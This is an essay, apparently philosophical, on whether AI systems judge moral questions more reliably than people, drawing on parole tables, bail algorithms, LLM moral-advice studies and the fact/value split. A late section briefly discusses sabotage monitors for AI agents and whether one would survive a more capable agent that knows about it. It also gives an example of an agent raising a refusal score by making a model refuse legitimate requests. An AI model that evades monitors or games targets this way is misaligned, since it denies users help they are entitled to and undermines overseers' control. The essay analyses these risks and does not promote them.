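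The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham about animals and Mill about women. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether such cases support today's utilitarians when they urge people to give more weight to future generations. She thought they did, although a fair test would also have to include the records of Kantians and others.

A fair test would also have to count the misses, and it is hard to say what a miss is. A utilitarian who approved of killing a healthy patient for his organs could claim to be ahead of his time on that question too, and there is no date by which he would have to admit he was wrong.

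Scoring by later opinion also assumes that opinion improves. A moral adviser in a country sliding into tyranny could score well by recommending whatever people would soon accept. McGrath notes that attitudes to same-sex couples changed very quickly during the 1990s, apparently because well-loved public figures came out as gay. Many people regard this change as progress, but admiration for celebrities could make a bad practice respectable in the same way.

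Persuasiveness is probably the least trustworthy substitute for an outcome measure. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be difficult to tell from rhetoric that merely justifies a conclusion. The paper also discusses debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by counting how often the correct side wins, but they can't do the same for disputed moral questions. Even if debate rewards the truth in arithmetic, it might reward eloquence in ethics, and researchers couldn't detect this from the record of wins.

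### What the gap leaves unproved

The missing outcome measure is also a problem for people who want to keep moral questions for humans. They can correctly say that there is no evidence that a machine would judge better, but that isn't evidence that people judge well. Before anyone had followed up the released prisoners, a parole interviewer could have truthfully said that nobody had shown a points table to be more accurate than he was, but that would have given the board no reason to trust his ratings.

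The results on inconsistency put an upper limit on how accurate people can be but don't show how accurate they are, so either judge could still be far better than the other.

A defender of human judgment might answer that people clearly know many moral truths. Kornblith points out in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?* that McGrath starts from this assumption, although many philosophers who study moral knowledge don't grant it. It is very plausible for some beliefs, since nobody needs a moral theory to know that rape is wrong. If people do know such things, that is some evidence of human competence. It also provides a few known answers for testing a machine, which would fail if it approved of rape.

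But the answer key would consist mainly of questions on which nearly everyone agrees, so it would do little to separate good judges from mediocre ones. Two advisers could get every easy question right and disagree about every hard one. Goldberg's inference from tasks with known answers to tasks without them was more secure, because his clinicians and their models differed in accuracy on the known cases. On questions of value, neither people nor machines could do much better than the other on the known cases.

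Other philosophers have tried to show that moral intuition is trustworthy in general. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, for example, treat moral intuition as a social practice and compare it with the practice of relying on perception. Eklund and Michaelson raise several worries about this theory and the comparison. One difference is that a person who doubts her eyes can touch the object or use a ruler, whereas a person who doubts a moral intuition mostly has to check it against other moral intuitions, her own or somebody else's.

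If moral questions have no right answers, it makes no sense to call a machine more reliable than people at answering them, so step 4 fails. For the same reason, people could not claim the right to decide on the ground that they judge more accurately. A relativist could still ask how well a machine works out what a particular person's own standards imply. That question has an answer, which the person herself might get wrong.

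If moral questions have right answers, a lack of evidence about both an ethics committee and an AI system doesn't make them equally likely to find those answers. Who should decide in the meantime is a separate question. A committee that rejects the system because the system has no record of correct moral verdicts is applying a standard that the committee has never met itself. The system's developer could fairly point this out, but that would not be a reason to buy the system.

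## How well AI systems judge moral questions

No AI system has a record of correct moral verdicts, but researchers have compared language models with people in other ways. Some ask volunteers to rate a model's moral advice. Others measure how closely the model agrees with philosophers, doctors or the public, or whether its answer changes when the same question is worded differently. A model could do well on all these measures without being right more often than people are, which is what step 4 requires.

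### From points table to language model

Burgess's table used records of which men had failed after release, but nobody has comparable records of which moral choices were right. Developers first train a language model to predict text, including much that people have written about right and wrong. They then train it on sample answers and human ratings to make it more likely to give answers people prefer. Its training data may contain thousands of opinions about assisted dying, but no record of which deaths were permissible.

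That makes a language model more like a model of the judge than like an actuarial rule. But each of Goldberg's models imitated one clinician and applied the same weights to every patient. A language model learns from a vast number of writers who disagree, and its answer can change when a question is reworded or repeated. It can therefore pick up prejudices those writers share without gaining the consistency that made Goldberg's formulas better than the clinicians.

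Training on ratings also complicates the tests. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites research showing that this training affects the length and format of a model's answers and how readily it agrees with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. The accuracy of Burgess's table did not depend on whether the parole board liked its predictions. But when researchers test a language model by asking people which moral advice they prefer, they measure something close to what its training rewarded.

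### Ratings of moral advice

In a Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to ethics in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

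At first the participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages. On average, they chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent writer in about three more pairs than they chose the student. The margin was about two pairs when they chose the passage they agreed with and about one when they chose the more virtuous writer, and there was no clear difference in compassion. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half the passages, and 80 per cent of participants correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time. So GPT-4 failed the Turing test, possibly in part because its answers seemed better than a student's.

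Nearly everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly rating how well each passage explained a verdict. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length when asked how the computer's answers differed.

Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder questions and compared GPT-4o with a more qualified human, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. But some of the columns may have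 been in GPT-4o's training data, a weakness that Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

Meincke and his co-authors avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas the column had published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, along with business students and online participants. Raters who scored single answers found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Raters who saw both answers preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

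The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The researchers collected these ratings in 2023, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Current models may give better advice, but the study can't show whether experts would think so.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models could pick out what matters morally in a situation. They first gave six models 12 scenarios from published research, and nearly 600 people compared the models' answers with one another and with laypeople's. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would beat the laypeople about 58 per cent of the time at identifying the morally important features. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on anything the assessors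 judged.

But published scenarios usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie" that show where the moral problem is. Kilov and colleagues then prepared 12 unpublished scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did worse than laypeople at identifying the important features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below laypeople, which means it would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with them. All six models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current systems. It suggests that tests with tidy scenarios can overstate how well a model would handle messier ones.

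The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and the assessors didn't rate them significantly above laypeople on any of the five questions. Philosophers may be no better at this. The researchers also picked the best of several answers for each scenario, which may have raised the laypeople's ratings. Or the assessors, who were members of the public, may not have recognised expert moral reasoning, in which case a high rating from them is weak evidence that a machine has expertise. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* similarly argues that people don't always recognise good advice and can see expertise where there is none.

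### Agreement with philosophers and the public

MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, relies on experts more directly. Philosophers wrote a list of marking criteria for each dilemma, and an AI system checks which of them a model's answer meets. Strong models typically meet only 60 to 75 per cent. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that the criteria partly explain these low scores, because 44 per cent of those in the public half of the collection were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. After the researchers had those criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 71 to 89 per cent.

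This is good evidence that the original wording lowered the scores. But GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the 13 models tested. The new scores also don't separate models well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89 per cent, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84. Without philosophers' answers to the same dilemmas, nobody knows whether 89 per cent is better or worse than a philosopher would do.

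The same researchers had found that leading models could list most of the considerations in the philosophers' schemes. Four small models did nearly as well, listing 81 to 86 per cent, but their ordinary answers to the dilemmas covered only 53 to 58 per cent. Listing considerations is apparently much easier than using them. Meehl's case readers similarly rated the separate factors usefully but made worthless overall predictions. A marking scheme that counts considerations mostly tests the part of the job that the case readers did well. The researchers say their method can't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons.

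Other studies compare models with the general public. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave several models choices like these and measured how much each characteristic changed the probability that a person would be spared. The table gives approximate results for most of the GPT-4o family, where zero means the characteristic made no difference.

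| Preference | People | GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
| Law-abiding people over others | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Younger people over older | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The models' answers showed the same preferences as the public's, but some of these preferences were much stronger in the models' answers. The models favoured the young over the old less strongly than the public did, which is an improvement for anyone who thinks a pensioner's life counts as much as a student's. A score for agreement with the public would still count this difference as an error, although such scores are useful to a developer who wants a model to represent public opinion.

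### Consistency

Consistency tests don't require anyone to supply the right answers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do less harm, and a yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one of those words however the question is worded. Their first study, as described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas.

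The models recommended inaction more often than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while people did not. Rewording a question could therefore change which act these models recommended. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

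The yes–no bias is more clearly a fault than omission bias. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether she should report a colleague who steals painkillers, then asks whether she should keep quiet, and it answers no both times. Unless the two answers together mean that either choice is acceptable, one of them is wrong. As with the doctor who reversed himself, inconsistency limits accuracy, so a model that contradicts itself like this on 40 per cent of dilemmas can be right at most 80 per cent of the time on average. Omission bias needn't involve contradiction, since a model could consistently favour inaction, and many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

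Some newer models are more consistent, at least in medicine. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. They asked each of 12 models every dilemma ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of the dilemmas. For three models, the researchers also reworded the morally important sentences, sometimes changing every word. Fewer than 9 per cent of the answers changed, compared with 3 per cent when they repeated the original wording. When they reversed the moral content of those sentences, 23 per cent of the answers changed.

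These results don't overturn Cheung and colleagues' findings, because rewording a patient's story is a different test from reversing a yes–no question. Other recent studies have found models to be inconsistent. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials and found that all of them were biased by characteristics that discrimination law protects. A model's apparent consistency therefore depends a good deal on what the researchers change.

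Chandak and colleagues also gave their dilemmas to 25 American physicians, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70 per cent of the votes. On the cases that divided the physicians, the models repeated their answers no less consistently. Their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, but a patient who asked the same model again would rarely get a different recommendation, and so might never learn that many doctors would have advised the opposite.

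A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. The models differed from one another in their priorities about as much as the physicians did. When two consistent models recommend opposite treatments for a case and only one treatment is right, one of the models is wrong nearly every time it judges that case. If a hospital relied on a single model, that model's bias would affect every patient.

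### Weights fitted to people's choices

Instead of asking a general-purpose model for a verdict, researchers can build a model of what particular people value. Rachel Freedman, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues have used this approach for allocating kidneys. The participants choose between pairs of hypothetical patients, and the researchers fit a weight to each characteristic. In a common version of the method, the probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B is

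1/(1 + *e*^(−*D*))

where *D* is the sum of the differences between the two patients, each multiplied by its weight. The computer looks for the weights that make the person's recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the fitted weights for one participant are 0.1 for each year of life a patient would gain and 0.3 for each year on the waiting list. Patient A would gain ten more years than B, but B has waited two years longer. *D* is then 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model predicts that the participant would choose A about 60 per cent of the time. A program that always gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score would choose A every time.

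The program removes inconsistency, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did. If the participant sometimes chooses B because she is tired or distracted, the program is an improvement by her own standards. But if she wavers because the two patients' claims are nearly equal, she might think a lottery is fairer than a rule under which patients like B always lose.

The program keeps any bias that regularly affects a participant's choices. Body weight was one of the details in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. If a participant passes over heavier patients out of distaste, the computer will fit a negative coefficient to body weight, and the program will count it against every heavy patient. The researchers could delete that term, but somebody would first have to judge that body weight shouldn't count. The choices alone can't settle this, because a participant acting on principle could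 make the same choices as one acting on prejudice.

Chandak and colleagues used a similar equation to estimate how much weight models and physicians gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. As a group, the physicians gave 44 per cent of the total weight to the patient's wishes. Most models fell within the range of the individual physicians, but GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro were outliers, giving the patient's wishes only 6 to 13 per cent.

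Estimates like these also depend on who decides which values an option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed only 59 per cent of the time, mostly because one saw a value at stake where the other didn't. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. Largely the same models remained closest to the physicians and furthest from them, so the comparison between models and physicians is more trustworthy than any one model's ranking of values.

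*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that imitated a single medical ethicist. She rated how strongly each of four duties applied to each possible response to a case, then said which response was right. The program found a rule that fitted all her verdicts and used it to predict what she would say about new cases. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

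### Artificial moral advisers

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed software that would take a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts and advise her on what those principles required. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) explain the idea and object to it in *Artificial Moral Advisors*. The software would have no emotions or favourites and would give the same advice whenever the facts and principles were the same. Experts would set some limits, such as a ban on recommending murder or theft.

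This proposal avoids part of the problem with step 4. The adviser only has to work out what follows from the user's principles, which it could do better than she can, so it doesn't need to identify the correct moral theory. Its advice might also prompt her to think again. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to be more altruistic and is advised to donate most of her disposable income. She could decide to give more, or realise that she had never wanted altruism to go that far.

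Their main objection is that people have no stable set of values to enter. Research in moral psychology suggests that people form moral preferences partly in response to wording, recent experience and the available options. A user is never free of these influences, so she can never report her true principles. Liu and colleagues also argue that this flexibility is often valuable, because people need to respond to new circumstances. An adviser that held a user to the principles she entered last year might ignore something important she had learned since.

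Values can change for good reasons, but people's answers can also change without good reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants seldom attributed their reversals to thought or discussion. An adviser could be useful just by telling a user that she had given the opposite answer a week before and asking what had changed. It wouldn't need to assume that either answer was her true view.

The limits set by experts can also conflict with other moral values. A ban on recommending violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker, and a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such conflicts to be rare. Liu and colleagues reply that moral values conflict every day, and the program would need a way to decide which takes priority. Whoever wrote that part of the program would be making moral judgments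 for the user.

Another worry is that users would lose the habit of moral thinking. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that under Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, a person only has to accept or reject the advice and needn't understand how it follows from her values. Some philosophers prefer a Socratic assistant, which would question the user's reasoning instead of giving a verdict. That might keep her thinking, but the choice of questions could still influence her. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites evidence that AI advice can subtly change people's moral judgments. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* adds that signs of emotion and confidence can make a chatbot seem more human, especially when it discusses moral questions.

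*Limitations of Computational Morality* contrasts moral advisers with cancer-detection systems, which developers can test for safety. It is much harder to say how to test a chatbot that may act as a friend, a therapist and a moral adviser to the same person. An adviser like the one Giubilini and Savulescu describe would be somewhat easier to test, because a developer could check whether its advice followed from the principles a user had entered. That check would catch faulty reasoning, but advice that followed from a cruel principle would pass unless the experts' limits ruled it out.

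## Separating predictions from values, and who decides

Most decisions that people call value judgments also depend on predictions. Whether to release a prisoner depends partly on what he will do outside, and whether to stop a treatment depends partly on how long the patient would live with it. A policy that reserves such decisions for people also leaves them the predictions, which a formula would often make more accurately. The obvious remedy is to split the decision, so that whichever person or formula predicts best makes the predictions and people supply the values. Two psychologists tried this in Denver in the 1970s.

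### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition because, they said, the usual round-nosed bullet often failed to stop a person who had been shot from firing back. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that this was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet under another name and would cause far worse injuries. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned it. According to Dawes, both sides turned to ballistics experts for support, and the public hearings became a debate over which bullet to use.

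The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought the two sides in the dispute over police bullets were arguing about two questions at once. What a police bullet ought to accomplish is a question of policy, while what a particular bullet does to a body is a question of ballistics. Officials and ballistics experts had each ended up answering the other's question without the expertise to do so.

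Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers which effects mattered to them. The three effects were stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each effect. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the effects, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights, and a formula combined the weights with the ratings.

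The ratings removed one source of the dispute by showing that a bullet could stop people better without being more destructive, which both sides had argued as if it were impossible. The risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders both depended mainly on how far a bullet penetrated, while stopping effectiveness depended on how wide a wound it made on entry. The formula selected a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less injurious than the chief's choice. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

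Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the *Pareto frontier*. Each of the rest was worse than another bullet on either stopping effectiveness or harm, and no better on the other measure. Ballistics alone could eliminate them, because nobody who wanted more stopping effectiveness and less harm had a reason to choose them, however they weighted the two.

Choosing among the remaining eight did depend on values, and equal weights were less neutral than they sound. Injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave penetration about twice the weight of stopping effectiveness. Suppose bullet A scores 80 for stopping and 50 for each kind of harm, and bullet B scores 50 and 30. With three equally weighted aims, A gets 80 − 50 − 50 = −20 and B gets 50 − 30 − 30 = −10, so B wins. If the council had merged the two harms into one aim,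 A would have won with 80 − 50 = 30 to B's 50 − 30 = 20. Ballistics tests can't settle whether to merge them. A police officer could complain that counting them separately stacked the list of aims against stopping power, and someone else could answer that a wounded suspect and a wounded passer-by are separate moral concerns, even if the same feature of the bullet endangers both.

Denver was also fortunate that the winning bullet beat the old one on every aim, so people with very different values could all prefer it. If the best bullets had all been more effective but also more harmful than the old one, the method would have shown the parties exactly what they disagreed about without settling the disagreement. The success Dawes reports is that everyone accepted the bullet, which doesn't show how it performed in later shootings.

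### What an error costs

Values also determine how high a risk has to be before anyone acts on it. Let *p* be the probability that a man will offend if released, *a* the cost of holding a man who would have stayed out of trouble, and *b* the cost of releasing a man who goes on to offend. Holding him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and releasing him has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Holding him is the cheaper choice when

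*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the board should hold anyone whose risk exceeds 50 per cent. If a wrongful detention counts four times as much as a missed offence, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 per cent. In Burgess's table, 76 per cent of the men with fewer than five points reoffended, and that is enough to hold a man with four points under some of these values but not others:

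| A wrongful detention counts | Detain if the risk exceeds | The man with four points |
|---|---|---|
| A third as much as a missed offence | 25% | Held |
| As much as a missed offence | 50% | Held |
| Twice as much | 67% | Held |
| Four times as much | 80% | Released |

Two boards could accept the same forecast and make opposite decisions without either of them having made a mistake about the man.

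The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a board's values from its threshold. A board that detains everyone with a risk above 30 per cent is treating a missed offence as a little more than twice as bad as a wrongful detention, even if its members have never discussed it. A board that decides by intuition also has thresholds, but they are harder to discover and probably vary from case to case.

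An error in the forecast can have the same effect as a change in values. Suppose a board sets its threshold at 80 per cent because it thinks a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a missed offence. Its table then becomes less accurate with age, as the models of kidney injury did, and gives 80 per cent for men whose true risk is 65 per cent. The board now detains these men as if a wrongful detention were less than twice as bad as a missed offence, though nobody voted for that change and the members may not notice it.

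Two critics, Remus and Jenicke, objected to the evidence for formulas. They argued that correlations are the wrong way to compare judges with formulas, because misclassifying patients or rejecting good students does harm. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, and a correlation is a good measure of how well a method does that. He also complained that the critics never specified how serious each kind of error would have to be for the clinicians to do better. His first reply works for admissions but not for parole, where the board has to decide how much risk is too much. The second is fair in both cases, since weighting the errors differently could change which method does better, but nobody can assume that the change would favour the clinician.

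### Bail and the aims a score leaves out

The threshold formula treats all offences as equally bad, which few people believe. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this kind of simplification could explain why an algorithm seemed to do better than judges at bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. The study compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's forecasts, using records from New York City and then a national data set.

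They faced the same difficulty as the researchers in Pennsylvania, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Their solution relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges being much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar hundred. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, it chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did.

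The later journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), reports that in one simulation the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without any increase in crime. (In the New York results, "crime" mainly means failing to come back to court, the risk that state law told judges to consider.)

But judges may have aims that the algorithm's score omits. A judge might care much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or might try to avoid jailing one racial group more than another. She could do badly on the algorithm's measure but well on her own. The researchers checked those aims separately. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to achieve the gains and reduce racial disparities at the same time. So neither aim explains the judges'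 poor results.

The judges could still have been pursuing a goal that nobody measured, such as keeping a mother at home with her children or letting a man keep his job. But Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence of error when they trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal, much as Goldberg's clinicians had. A judge who wants to keep families together should do so consistently, which would make her decisions fairly easy to predict from whether the defendant has children at home.

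The study's advice is to state the full range of aims before comparing judges with an algorithm. This matters outside research too, because criminal justice systems already use algorithms widely (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021, *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*). For example, a court might adopt a score that predicts missed court dates and later treat it as a measure of dangerousness, changing its aim without deciding to.

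### Whether facts and values come apart

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the factual part of a decision from value judgments. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* argues that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The paper also discusses more common arguments, that having a science at all involves a value judgment, that choosing a problem does, and that scientists are human and have prejudices. These are easier to answer, because opponents could reply that none of these value judgments is part of the reasoning itself.

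The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. The parole threshold works this way. The table gives the probability, 76 per cent, and the board decides how much each kind of mistake matters. Rudner had anticipated the reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that it is correct. That is true, but a follow-up of released prisoners can at least detect an error in the probability.

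The sociologist Allan Mazur defended a more modest separation in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981). He considered proposals for a science court, in which expert judges would hear both sides of a technical controversy. He thought such a court could be useful if it removed the blatant value judgments from its statements of fact, even if traces of others remained. His example of a disputed claim was that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. It is very difficult to show that something has no effect, so the court's finding depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. The court will probably clear the juice if it requires proof of harm, but probably won't if it requires proof of safety. The choice between these rules is partly a value judgment, but the court can state it openly and leave it to someone else.

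Value judgments are harder to notice when they are built into the choice of outcome to predict. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care, because billing records were easy to get. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18 to 47 per cent. The cost forecasts were reasonably accurate, but whoever chose cost as the target had also decided, probably without meaning to, to continue an existing disparity in care.

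*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict one thing while their designers hope to learn another. A website that recommends videos predicts what people will click on, but its designers want to know what people prefer, and people sometimes click mindlessly. An algorithm that imitates a radiologist's quick diagnoses will miss what she would have concluded after more thought. A machine trained to predict moral verdicts could have the same problem, since the verdict a person gives in ten seconds may differ from one she would still defend a month later.

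Cost-benefit analysis is an attempt to measure the values as well. Economists ask what people would pay for a benefit or to avoid a risk, then add up the amounts. The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments* contrasts Brian Mannix's view that the method is a largely objective way to find out what the public values with Adam Finkel's view that it depends on hidden value judgments. Finkel's view seems closer to the truth, at least where incomes are unequal. A rich person will usually pay more than a poor person to avoid the same injury, so adding up the payments gives the rich person's safety more weight. An analyst can correct for income, but has to decide by how much.

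In medicine, the patient often has the best claim to supply the values. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. McDougall argues that medicine may return to paternalism if such a system contains fixed and hidden value judgments. For example, software that ranks treatments by expected survival would put a harsh chemotherapy first even for a patient who would rather have four good months than seven bad ones. McDougall recommends "value-flexible" systems, which would respond to each patient's goals. This is Hammond and Adelman's method with different weights for each person, and it doesn't require anybody to know which weights are correct.

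The objection is right that predictions are never completely separate from values. But people found the hidden value choices in these cases because someone compared what a system predicted with what people wanted from it. A doctor who combines survival and comfort in her head also makes a value choice, but there is no target variable for anyone to inspect.

### Which parts of alignment research can be scored

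Alignment research mixes forecasts and values in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory wants a monitor, a program that checks an AI agent's work for sabotage. Researchers can compare two monitors by planting sabotage in a thousand work logs and counting how much each one catches. How readily the monitor should sound the alarm depends on how bad a missed act of sabotage is compared with a needless interruption. If it is 99 times as bad, the laboratory should investigate whenever the probability of sabotage exceeds one per cent. An AI agent could design and test the monitors, while people decided how much worse one error is than the other.

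It is harder to predict whether the monitor will still work on a much more capable agent that knows about it. This is a purely factual question, but nobody can check the answer before such an agent exists, and by then a mistake might do serious harm. So some of the technical work that many plans would leave to machines is as hard to check as a moral judgment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* centres on this difficulty. He is more optimistic about automating empirical research, where experiments show whether an idea worked, than about automating conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs can do little to settle whether an argument is sound. Someone who reviews an AI system's argument that a training method is safe gets reactions from colleagues, as a moral philosopher does, but may never learn whether she was right. The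 record of expert judgment gives her little reason to trust her first impression of such an argument, and no reason to trust the system's confidence.

Setting research priorities involves both deciding what matters most and predicting which projects will succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. A laboratory could test the predictions by having its researchers and an AI system each write down, before 50 projects began, the probability that each project would meet its goal, then comparing their Brier scores a year later. If the system's forecasts were clearly more accurate, the laboratory would have a good reason to use them when choosing projects. People could still decide how much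 a project to prevent misuse was worth compared with a project to prevent loss of control.

Someone has to monitor the targets even when the work is measurable. Suppose an agent has to increase the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. It may succeed by making the model refuse a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal. The score would improve, and only someone who remembered its purpose would object. People who reserve value judgments for themselves must therefore keep some control over the outcome measures, which engineers often treat as a technical detail.

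### Who decides when nobody's accuracy is known

After a hospital or laboratory has separated out every forecast it can, someone still has to decide the remaining questions, on which neither people nor machines have a track record. Legal scholars have debated a version of this problem as a right to a human decision. Defenders of machines often reply that complaints about machines' bias or lack of respect for dignity apply to people as well, so all anyone can claim is a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox (2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*.

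Cox answers that the argument assumes people know what "better" means. A person can have all the facts and still not know what she ought to do, which philosophers call *normative uncertainty*. Engineers usually deal with it by picking an objective and building it into the machine. (Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge with unlimited abilities, and Cox thinks it dangerous to build a Hercules if you aren't sure what he should do.)

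Cox has two objections to simply picking the likelier moral view. The first is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose a designer thinks it 60 per cent likely that detaining people to prevent future crimes is acceptable, and 40 per cent likely that it is a grave injustice. For one defendant, detention would be a gain of 1 on the first view and a loss of 10 on the second. A machine built on the likelier view would detain him, even though the expected value of doing so is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The second objection is that picking one view can violate *dominance*, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another on every view you take seriously, and better on some, you should prefer it. If a curfew would prevent as much crime as jail, a machine built only on the first view might be indifferent between them. The curfew is the better choice, because it is much less unjust if the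 second view is right.

The designer could build in both views and their probabilities, but the 60/40 split would then be fixed, and it isn't obvious that a gain on one moral theory and a loss on another can be measured on the same scale. The argument also doesn't show that people handle their moral uncertainty well. Cox thinks it undermines a popular argument for human judges, that they can explain their decisions and machines can't. A judge torn between two legal theories may sensibly choose the ruling that is tolerable on both, but her written opinion will usually defend it on only one, so it doesn't give her real reason.

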